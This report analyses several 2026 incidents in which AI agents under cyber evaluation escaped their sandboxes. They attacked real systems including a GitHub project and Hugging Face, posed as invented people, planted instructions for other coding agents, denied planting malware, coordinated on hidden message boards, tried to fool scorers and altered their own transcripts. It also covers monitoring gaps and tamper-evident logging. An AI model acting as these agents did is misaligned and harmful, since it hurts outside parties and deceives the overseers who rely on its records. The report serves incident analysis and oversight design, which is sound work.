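A network alarm led the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to discover an incident of its own within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

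The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. The agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

Over the following hours and days, the institute reviewed all 122 runs with automated transcript scanning and manual expert analysis. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The 44 runs with other models had none.

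The most serious sequence spans 34.5 hours in the timeline that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces from the institute's technical report. The agent had apparently mistaken an unrelated GitHub project for part of the exercise. It tried to get its code accepted by inventing a second person to endorse it, emailing the maintainers under false names, and hiding instructions for other people's coding agents in a bug report. A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this, then used its second account to support the denial. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

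These agents also left material for each other. One posted messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that an agent from another laboratory had left in public. A reviewer with only the GPT-5.6 Sol transcript could see the token in use but would need the other agent's transcript to learn where it came from. The affected runs were not independent, so the 21% and 3% are unreliable estimates of how often each model would do this on its own.

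The share of affected runs was 8% at the institute and 0.004% in Anthropic's July search. Most of this difference probably comes from what each organisation counted and where it looked. Anthropic counted successful intrusions in a very large and varied collection of runs, while the institute counted unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, in one exercise with open internet access. In some of the institute's runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope.

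Anthropic's first-stage filter would be of little use here, because public web addresses are normal in runs where the agent may use the internet to download tools. The reviewers instead had to judge what the agent did on each site, which is practical for 122 runs but much harder for millions.

The institute still caught the activity partly by luck. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions, and this set off an alarm in general security monitoring. The institute had no live monitor designed for the evaluation itself. If the agent had used only an ordinary connection to GitHub, that alarm would not have sounded, and the activity might have continued for longer. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

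### Other laboratories and Irregular

OpenAI's models also reached a real website from an Irregular evaluation. OpenAI says Irregular reported the incident to it on July 29, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its own findings. The models were working on CTF-style challenges and had been told they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured. The name of one fictional target matched a real domain. A model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability in the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it.

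This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, in which Claude found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not name the companies their models attacked, so it is unclear whether both labs' models entered the same one.

The accounts also differ on why the internet was available. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration, and Anthropic cites both that and a misunderstanding with Irregular. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. These explanations could all be true if Irregular opened the connection on purpose for some tests and the developers expected it to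 be closed. Transcripts cannot settle the matter, but the configuration history and the messages in which the companies agreed on the setup might.

OpenAI's account gives neither the number of affected runs nor the total searched, so there is no rate to compare with Anthropic's. It said on August 4 that Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no impact beyond the affected site's own data.

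The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". The third lab is reportedly Meta. Without a first-hand account from Meta or Irregular, the Meta case is only weak evidence that the shared environment was the main problem. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases are fairly good evidence on their own, since models from two developers reached the internet from the same company's tests. A developer searching only its own transcripts would see just part of the problem, while Irregular could check the environment for all its clients at once.

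### What old transcripts can establish

A transcript can show which commands an agent ran, which addresses it contacted and what responses it received. This information was enough for Anthropic to identify the victims and to conclude that its models had relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than on complex or previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The transcript is weaker evidence of what happened on the victim's side. For example, Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security vendors that scan new packages in sandboxes. The owners of those systems could better confirm this and determine what the package did after installation, if they still have the logs.

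Investigators can also misread a good record. Anthropic's later assessment first said that the malicious package had been online for about 90 minutes and that the internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. On September 10 the company corrected this to less than an hour and one system. Its July report had already given roughly an hour and one compromised company, so the errors arose in the later analysis. After restarting the models from points in the transcripts, Anthropic also withdrew its confident July claims about what they had believed.

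### Why a later search cannot replace live monitoring

The PyPI package was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it. Even searching each day's transcripts that evening would have been too late to prevent this. The UK institute responded quickly, but containment still took about an hour after the alarm. A monitor would have had to block the upload to prevent the installations. Anthropic says its new live monitor blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

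A false alarm during live monitoring interrupts the test. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions and ended the run at the first alarm, it would stop about 85% of harmless runs of that length (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁸¹, assuming independent errors). To stop only about 2% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.001% per action. A monitor that flags so few harmless actions may also miss some ambiguous ones. A later search of the stored run can use a lower threshold for flagging actions, because a false alarm then takes a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the run.

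## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion that led Anthropic to search its old runs left records at OpenAI, at Hugging Face, and on a third party's machine. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed the attack from a different part of these records. Their accounts agree on most of what the agents did but differ on why.

### From the first warnings to the disclosure

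OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must write a working attack that uses a given software flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory and use flaws in the server to reach the internet.

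The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| June 27 | A security tool reports port scanning; staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Agent traffic makes Artifactory unavailable; after an alert, staff discover the compromise and take the server offline |
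| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| July 9 | Agents take control of an outside test application hosted by the cloud company Modal |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| July 11 | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, then run commands there |
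| July 12–13 | Agents spread to other Hugging Face systems until the company shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

The agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access to one group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

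The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail because OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by asking for help.

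Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account, which made a coincidence very unlikely. The credentials alone would not have proved the connection if they were among those that agents had found on the public internet, because another attacker could have found them there too.

### Three sets of records

| Investigators | Main records | What the records showed best | What they lacked |
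|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agent logs from the outside test application; its own server logs | Commands and their effects on Hugging Face | The models' reasoning |
| OpenAI | Security and server logs, preserved files, transcripts | The route out of OpenAI's network, and which model ran each agent | A direct view of Hugging Face's systems |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning; a copy of the main message board | How agents cooperated and why they joined | Direct access to either company's systems |

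Hugging Face published its technical timeline on July 27, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had used the test application on Modal as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched these with logs from its own servers. The agents had encrypted many of their programs and split them into pieces, and Hugging Face decoded most of these with open-weight AI models, in particular GLM-5.2. It recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

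This number covers all actions, not only successful attacks. Fortune (2026) reports from the same timeline that most of the actions failed. The daily figures in noze's article place 4,914 actions, about 28% of the total, on July 9 and 10, before any agent had reached Hugging Face's internal files. Many of these were probably preparation.

The count is also incomplete because some agents contacted Hugging Face through Artifactory or a website-screenshot service, without using the base on Modal. Those requests might appear in Hugging Face's server logs, but would not appear in the agent logs from the base.

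OpenAI had evidence from inside its own network and could trace an agent's actions back to a particular run and model. Its report gives times for the main steps, including the first file read from Hugging Face and the first command run there. OpenAI could not directly observe what happened inside Hugging Face.

The third reconstruction is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The board held only a little over 70,000 separate messages and files, because agents split each file they posted into hundreds or thousands of entries.

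The three accounts are not independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies for some technical details, and their work informed OpenAI's report. A claim that appears in all three accounts may therefore have a single source.

Some of the timings do offer a partial check. The researchers estimated the time of each action, mostly from clock readings in the transcripts. They put the discovery of the credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, the first file read at about 04:40 on July 11, and the first command at about 16:00 that day. OpenAI gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. The researchers had seen earlier public timelines, so the check was not blind, but it suggests they placed the main events correctly. A smaller discrepancy is that OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials in the July 10 discovery, while the researchers mention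 two.

### Which models, and how many agents?

When Hugging Face first reported the attack, it did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent framework that worked through a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The later timeline refers to "the agent", as if there were only one. Many agents sent commands through the same outside base, so Hugging Face probably couldn't tell from its logs how many separate runs were involved.

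OpenAI could match the activity to its own runs. It identified an unreleased internal research model as the main attacker and GPT-5.6 Sol as a second participant. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. They cannot rule out a small contribution from other models.

The smaller share still included serious actions. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

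Neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model, so the 95% and 5% figures don't show how likely each model was to attack. If OpenAI had launched 19 times as many agents with the internal model as with the other, the two models would have been equally likely to attack.

A search of the transcripts for the message board's address returned 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 agents joined the attack. If they split 95–5 between the two models, 665 internal-model agents and 35 GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined, or about 62% and 29% of those that found the board. This comparison is rough, and the difference may have causes other than the models' dispositions. For example, OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board, and the two groups may have had different limits.

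The researchers counted about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. The first number is more reliable because anyone with the transcripts could repeat the text search behind it. The second comes from using GPT-5.6 Sol to classify each transcript, and it includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials. A count of agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers would presumably be much smaller.

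The researchers first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set over-represented agents that joined the attack, so any estimate of the participation rate from it would have been too high. The later search by board address also returned agents that had used the board for other purposes. Even so, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

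### Test answers or the scorer?

In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI similarly says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face's evidence about the agents' motive is that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents wanted material about their tests, but the timeline presents the motive as an inference. The same datasets might have interested an agent looking for clues about the scorer.

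According to the researchers, within hours of starting the main message board, agents worked out how ExploitGym generated the flags they had to submit, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts. They didn't submit the calculated flags because they expected the scorer to fail any run in which an agent had calculated the flag instead of using the intended software flaw.

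As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's setup made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained the flags. Some hoped to find the scorer's code on Hugging Face, or records of other runs that would show how it graded them.

An agent that knew the flag could still have wanted a stolen solution. A full solution includes a working attack, and an agent that ran it would have passed even the strict check that the agents imagined. The researchers respond that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task would have no working attack to steal.

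OpenAI's figures support this answer. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task may be solvable, and an agent might have hoped that somebody had solved it. But most of the tasks that agents discussed were those least likely to have a solution.

Wijk and colleagues also asked AI agents to label the motives of 100 attackers from their transcripts. The agents labeled 97 attackers as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or recorded runs, 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When they had to choose a main motive for each attacker, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or recorded runs for about 30.

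These labels are less reliable than the exact counts make them look. The researchers did not have time to check them in detail. The second category also mixes solutions with recorded runs, which an agent might have wanted in order to study the scorer. If people reread the transcripts and moved 16 of the 60 agents from the scorer category to the solutions category, the order would reverse.

The 100 agents also joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on July 11, the busiest hour for new participants. By then another agent had shown how to read files from Hugging Face's servers. The sample therefore provides little evidence about why the attack began.

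The search for credentials seems to have started with the agent that founded the board. It had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with another model's recorded CyberGym runs, and thought they might be useful. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". It reasoned that even logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas. This suggests the agents were looking for help with the task more than studying the scorer, although recorded runs could have helped with either.

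On balance, the researchers' reading fits most of the agents that joined later, and it explains why agents with the correct flags kept going. It is less convincing for the agents that started the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI are probably right that many agents wanted solutions, but wrong to treat this as the only motive. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to share with the others.

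How best to prevent similar attacks depends on the agents' motive. If agents attacked Hugging Face only to get solutions, evaluators could reduce the incentive by keeping solutions off shared sites. This would do little to stop agents that wanted to understand the scorer. Removing impossible tasks and stating how the scorer works might help more with those agents.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

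Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. For each of 12 questions, such as whether an agent had considered alerting a human, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. It listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched some of the transcripts for context, and wrote a report. The researchers read selected passages and tried to check the main claims.

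Checking was difficult because the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. A short message on the board might also make sense only to someone who knew what its author had been doing over the previous several hours. The researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

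They caught several errors by the AI agents:

- One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, of which only 3 to 6 were real.
- An early search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own transcripts.
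- The classifier had so much trouble telling attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the researchers merged the two categories.

In another case, an AI agent's summary was factually correct but misleading. An attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it a harmless diagnostic test, but the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI agent to review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

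The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This could make the attackers seem more honest or their cooperation seem more impressive than it was. Reading more transcripts would not average out this bias, since the same model read nearly all of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were asking a model to report on misconduct by copies of itself and by a related model. They worried that it might lie in its analysis, and that reading about agents working together could make this more likely. They did not notice any lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

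The ordinary errors are better documented than this risk, and they would be a reason for caution with any model. But an uninvolved model would have been a useful check. The researchers could have used one from another developer to label the same 100 attackers, then read the transcripts themselves where the two models disagreed. OpenAI might have had to agree to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have avoided this by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

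Hugging Face used an outside model, GLM-5.2, to decode programs. If it decodes a program correctly, the result is readable code that an analyst can run or compare with the server logs. There is no similar test for whether an agent was mainly interested in the scorer, so that judgment is harder to check.

The researchers say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which is easy to believe given the reading estimate. The reliability of their findings varies with the method. The number of agents on the board comes from an exact search, and people could check the main events against quoted messages and OpenAI's logs. The estimates of motive depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

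### Why the warnings did not stop the attack

A warning can fail because nobody recorded the evidence, nobody looked at it, or the people who understood it did not get anyone to act. In this incident, OpenAI had recorded much of the evidence.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports that agents had already used Artifactory to reach the internet by then, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It does not say what the team did about its findings.

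The clearest failure to escalate followed the alert on June 27. The security tool detected the port scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Their diagnosis was largely correct, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

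On July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a serious compromise. They took the server offline, and over the next day OpenAI blocked the weaknesses the agents had used and reported the main one to Artifactory's developer. OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in Artifactory and did not address the agents' tendency to look for such flaws or to work together. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it on June 27.

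OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents reached an outside website a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8 and started a new message board that afternoon. The staff who approved the restart may not have known about the first board. If they had, they might have checked for a second.

From July 8 to July 13, the main problem was that nobody was reading the transcripts. They contained statements such as "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", which would have alerted almost any reader. But OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning concentrated on coding by its staff, and it did not report any alert about the Hugging Face attack during those days. Better logs would not have helped much without a person or program to examine them.

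One weakness in the logging was that, before the rebuild, many runs shared the same Artifactory credential, so a login record alone could not show which agent had acted. This probably slowed the investigation, but it does not explain the decision on June 27, because responders had already identified the evaluation.

The last missed opportunity came after the attack. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not suspect that its own agents were responsible. Searching its recent cyber runs for Hugging Face's name would probably have turned up hundreds of the attacking agents that day. OpenAI discovered the connection three days later, and only because agents had gone on to attack its own infrastructure and set off another alert.

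## Testing whether the record is complete and unaltered

A transcript that lacks an hour of activity can look the same as a complete one, so investigators usually need a second record of the same events to find the gap. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' message board served as that second record. Each message on the board came from an agent's action, which should also appear in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues used this link to estimate how much their transcripts left out.

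### Tracing 100 messages

The researchers randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between July 7 and 13. An AI agent searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each message, and tried other methods when the first search failed.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
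| Found the agent, but a container reset erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script posted the message, but not the moment of posting | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101 in both METR's and Redwood Research's editions of the report. The middle four rows total seven messages, but the accompanying text gives six. The table probably counts one message twice, because one of the three late messages came from a background process and so fits two rows.

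Chance in the draw is a larger source of error. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range for the true share. For an observed share p = 0.93, a sample of n = 100 and 95% confidence (z = 1.96), it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.949 ± 0.054) / 1.038

The transcripts therefore contain the original action for about 86% to 97% of the messages. The researchers estimate that the transcripts cover "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board. If the search had found exactly 90 messages, the interval would have been 83% to 94%.

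The interval doesn't account for search errors. In an earlier round with fewer transcripts, the researchers' AI agent found the writers of 3 out of 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found 6. A careless search makes the record look less complete than it is. Telling an AI agent to keep trying could make the record look too complete if the agent starts to accept weak matches, and the appendix describes no manual check of the 93.

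### Missing agents and missing activity

The sample measures two kinds of gap. An agent is missing if the set does not include the writer's transcript, and some of a known agent's activity is missing if the set includes the transcript but not the action. Investigators can look for missing agents by searching more widely, but they need another log to recover activity that a transcript has lost.

According to the count in the text, the search identified the agent for 99 of the 100 messages, a share with an interval of about 95% to nearly 100%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports.

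This is a share of messages, and the share of agents could be quite different. About 1,200 agents sent roughly 63,000 messages, an average of more than 50 each. Suppose the set lacked another 100 agents that had each posted once. They would make up 8% of agents but less than 0.2% of messages, and a sample of 100 messages would have about a 15% chance of including any of theirs. Agents that read the board without posting would not appear in the sample.

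Container resets caused some of the missing activity. A reset wiped the agent's recent activity from its transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. Both reset cases in the sample came from the same agent. In its later reasoning, that agent mentioned messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

The researchers also estimated the loss from resets by taking the resets whose length they could judge and assuming that the others were similar. This suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of the running time after the agents found the board. The researchers lowered the figure to 3–4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers cannot check the adjustment. They note that the result agrees with the message tracing, but two cases in 100 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.6% to 7%, so the agreement is weak support.

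The losses were also uneven over time, because resets came in waves. The two largest waves were late on July 10 and early on July 11, shortly before agents first read files from Hugging Face's servers. The transcripts may therefore be missing more than the average of 3–4% around the start of the attack.

Other transcripts seem to stop too early. The three late messages in the sample appeared 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the last entry in the writer's transcript. The last message came from the background process. Its container was still running, so the agent probably was too, but the container may have kept running after the agent stopped. The missing endings are one reason the researchers could say little about how agents tried to cheat at final submission.

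### Why the first 285 transcripts were not enough

OpenAI supplied the first 285 or so transcripts in two batches, of about 80 and 200. It selected them by searching for traces such as Hugging Face's domain, the outside base on Modal, and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. A search like this tends to find the steps investigators already know about.

The later set of 1,196 came from a single rule, which was to search ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the main message board's address. Anyone who reads the rule can tell what it would include or leave out.

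Message tracing had shown that OpenAI's first selection of 285 transcripts, chosen for their connection to the attack on Hugging Face, left out the agents that wrote most of the messages about it. OpenAI repeated the researchers' test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25% of these to the selected transcripts and estimated the true share at roughly 30% because the search had missed some matches.

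The second rule also has a gap. The two sets contain 1,481 transcripts in total, but the researchers reviewed only about 1,300 different ones, so about 180 must belong to both sets and roughly 100 only to the first. The researchers do not explain why the address search missed these. Some may fall outside the search's dates, or come from agents that showed signs of the intrusion but never used the main board. If some do come from such agents, others like them could be missing from both sets, and tracing messages from the board would not reveal them.

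### What the message board left out

The copy of the board was also incomplete. It came from one storage area on the package server Artifactory, which held about 20 million files and directories. The researchers worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with the agents' usual prefix. They examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

Agents had also left messages in other parts of Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that the main area holds at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server, which the researchers found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. The researchers judged that this traffic was a small minority, but they gave no percentage.

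None of these estimates applies before July 7. When OpenAI replaced the compromised server on July 6, it erased the messages on the old one. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so they had little evidence about how agents had cooperated in June.

Investigators can also look for messages that appear in a transcript but not on the board, which might mean that somebody deleted them. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to extract messages from the transcripts and got about 110,000 that seemed distinct, compared with a little over 70,000 messages and files on the board. They attribute the excess to duplicates and, more often, to messages that agents tried and failed to post. Any deleted messages would be part of the same excess. The server's replies in the transcripts could distinguish failed posts from deleted messages, since a failed post should have an error and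 a deleted message should have a confirmation that it was posted. The researchers do not report making this check.

The researchers searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages and found some, but none that succeeded. But the transcripts mostly end by July 13, a week before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they could not rule it out. A digest of the board from July 13, stored elsewhere, would have let them test for changes during that week.

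### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To reconstruct these, the researchers looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a dated reply from a web server. They then assumed that all the steps between two such readings took equally long.

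Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260. Dividing the time evenly gives 30 seconds per step and puts step 220 at 10:10. But if the agent spent the first 25 minutes waiting for one scan, the other 59 steps took place in the last five minutes, and step 220 was at about 10:27.

The researchers tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from those around it. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the errors were under about 12 seconds, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had others close by.

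OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The researchers had clock readings for ten of them, which were right to within a few seconds, and had estimated the other ten from between readings, which were right to within a few minutes. This check is more independent but very small. If a quarter of the estimates between readings were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time. The check also left out actions before the first reading and after the last one, where the researchers warn that times may be off by hours.

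The estimates are accurate enough to order the main stages of the attack, which were hours apart. They are too rough to show which of two agents made a discovery first if both made it within minutes of each other, or to match a command to one of many network connections. An evaluator whose harness logs the time of every tool call doesn't need this reconstruction.

### Protecting the record from the agent

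Wijk and colleagues found small alterations made by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. These were easy to spot, and the reviewers saw no larger or subtler ones. But a successful alteration may leave no sign in the transcript, so even a careful reading cannot establish that the other transcripts are accurate. Investigators need to compare the transcripts with a record that the agents could not change.

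Logs made outside the sandbox can be used to check the record if the evaluator sends them to append-only storage, which allows new entries but not edits or deletions. The storage should have its own administrators and credentials. If it shares them with the research network, an agent that takes over the network may be able to change old entries.

A hash chain makes changes to a stored log detectable. Suppose a logger outside the sandbox writes three records:

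1. The agent scans the target.
2. The agent connects to an outside server.
3. The agent submits the flag.

The logger starts with a fixed value, h₀, and computes a message digest for each record from the record's text and the previous digest:

- h₁ = H(h₀, record₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, record₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, record₃)

It stores each digest with its record and sends a copy of h₃ to another organisation. The calculation of h₃ includes h₂, so a change to record 2 changes both digests.

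| Attempt to falsify the log | Detectable from the chain alone? | Detectable with the outside copy of h₃? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit record 2 and leave the digests alone | Yes | Yes |
| Delete record 2 and leave the other digests alone | Yes | Yes |
| Remove record 3 and h₃ from the end | No | Yes |
| Edit record 2 and recompute h₂ and h₃ | No | Yes |
| Never write record 2 | No | No |
| Write a false record 2 | No | No |

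In the first two cases, the stored digests no longer match the records. In the next two, whoever changed the log left a consistent chain, but its last digest differs from the outside copy. In the last two, the log was already wrong when the logger computed the digests, so every later check succeeds.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, includes a working chain of this kind. Each entry has a sequence number, and the checking program reports whether the first fault is a missing number, a broken link or changed content. The paper acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the entire table, only an outside copy will reveal it. The system can also erase the stored contents of old entries without breaking the chain. This could help evaluators who don't want to keep attack code for years, but later investigators couldn't read the erased contents.

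The evaluator has to send digests out during the run, because an intruder who controls the logger can rewrite anything logged since the last one. If an eight-hour run has 500 turns, or about one a minute, sending a digest every ten minutes leaves up to ten turns exposed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes several refinements, including a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that prevents an intruder from secretly altering entries made before the break-in. Another, by Crosby and Wallach, arranges the digests in a tree, so a checker can verify one entry among a million using only about 20 digests instead of the whole chain.

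Researchers disagree about where to keep the outside copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts digests on a blockchain so that third parties can check the log without trusting whoever runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also uses a blockchain, but accepts that timestamping services and public transparency logs may do a similar job. It warns that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the storage. For most evaluations, it would probably be enough to send the latest digest regularly to the model's developer or an outside auditor, as long as the evaluator cannot change the recipient's copy.

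None of these systems solves the problem in the last two rows of the table. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the software can protect only the events that reach it.

### Comparing independent records

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and does not log it. The agent's log, signatures and digests are identical in both histories. A checker who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so the log cannot support the claim. If every email had to pass through a mail gateway run by another team, the gateway's log would reveal the third one.

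The same reasoning applies if an evaluator claims that an agent contacted nothing outside the test network. The transcript cannot support this claim, even with a valid hash chain, but a log from a firewall that every connection must cross might. A single authenticated connection to an outside address disproves the claim, even if the rest of the record is full of gaps. If the evidence neither proves nor disproves the claim, Zhao recommends that auditors call it "undecidable" and name the missing record. An evaluator who has lost the firewall log should therefore not report that the agent stayed inside the network.

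Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. That assumption is too generous for cyber evaluations, given the alterations in the Hugging Face transcripts. If an agent can add false entries, its own log is not sufficient proof that an action took place, which strengthens the argument for a second record.

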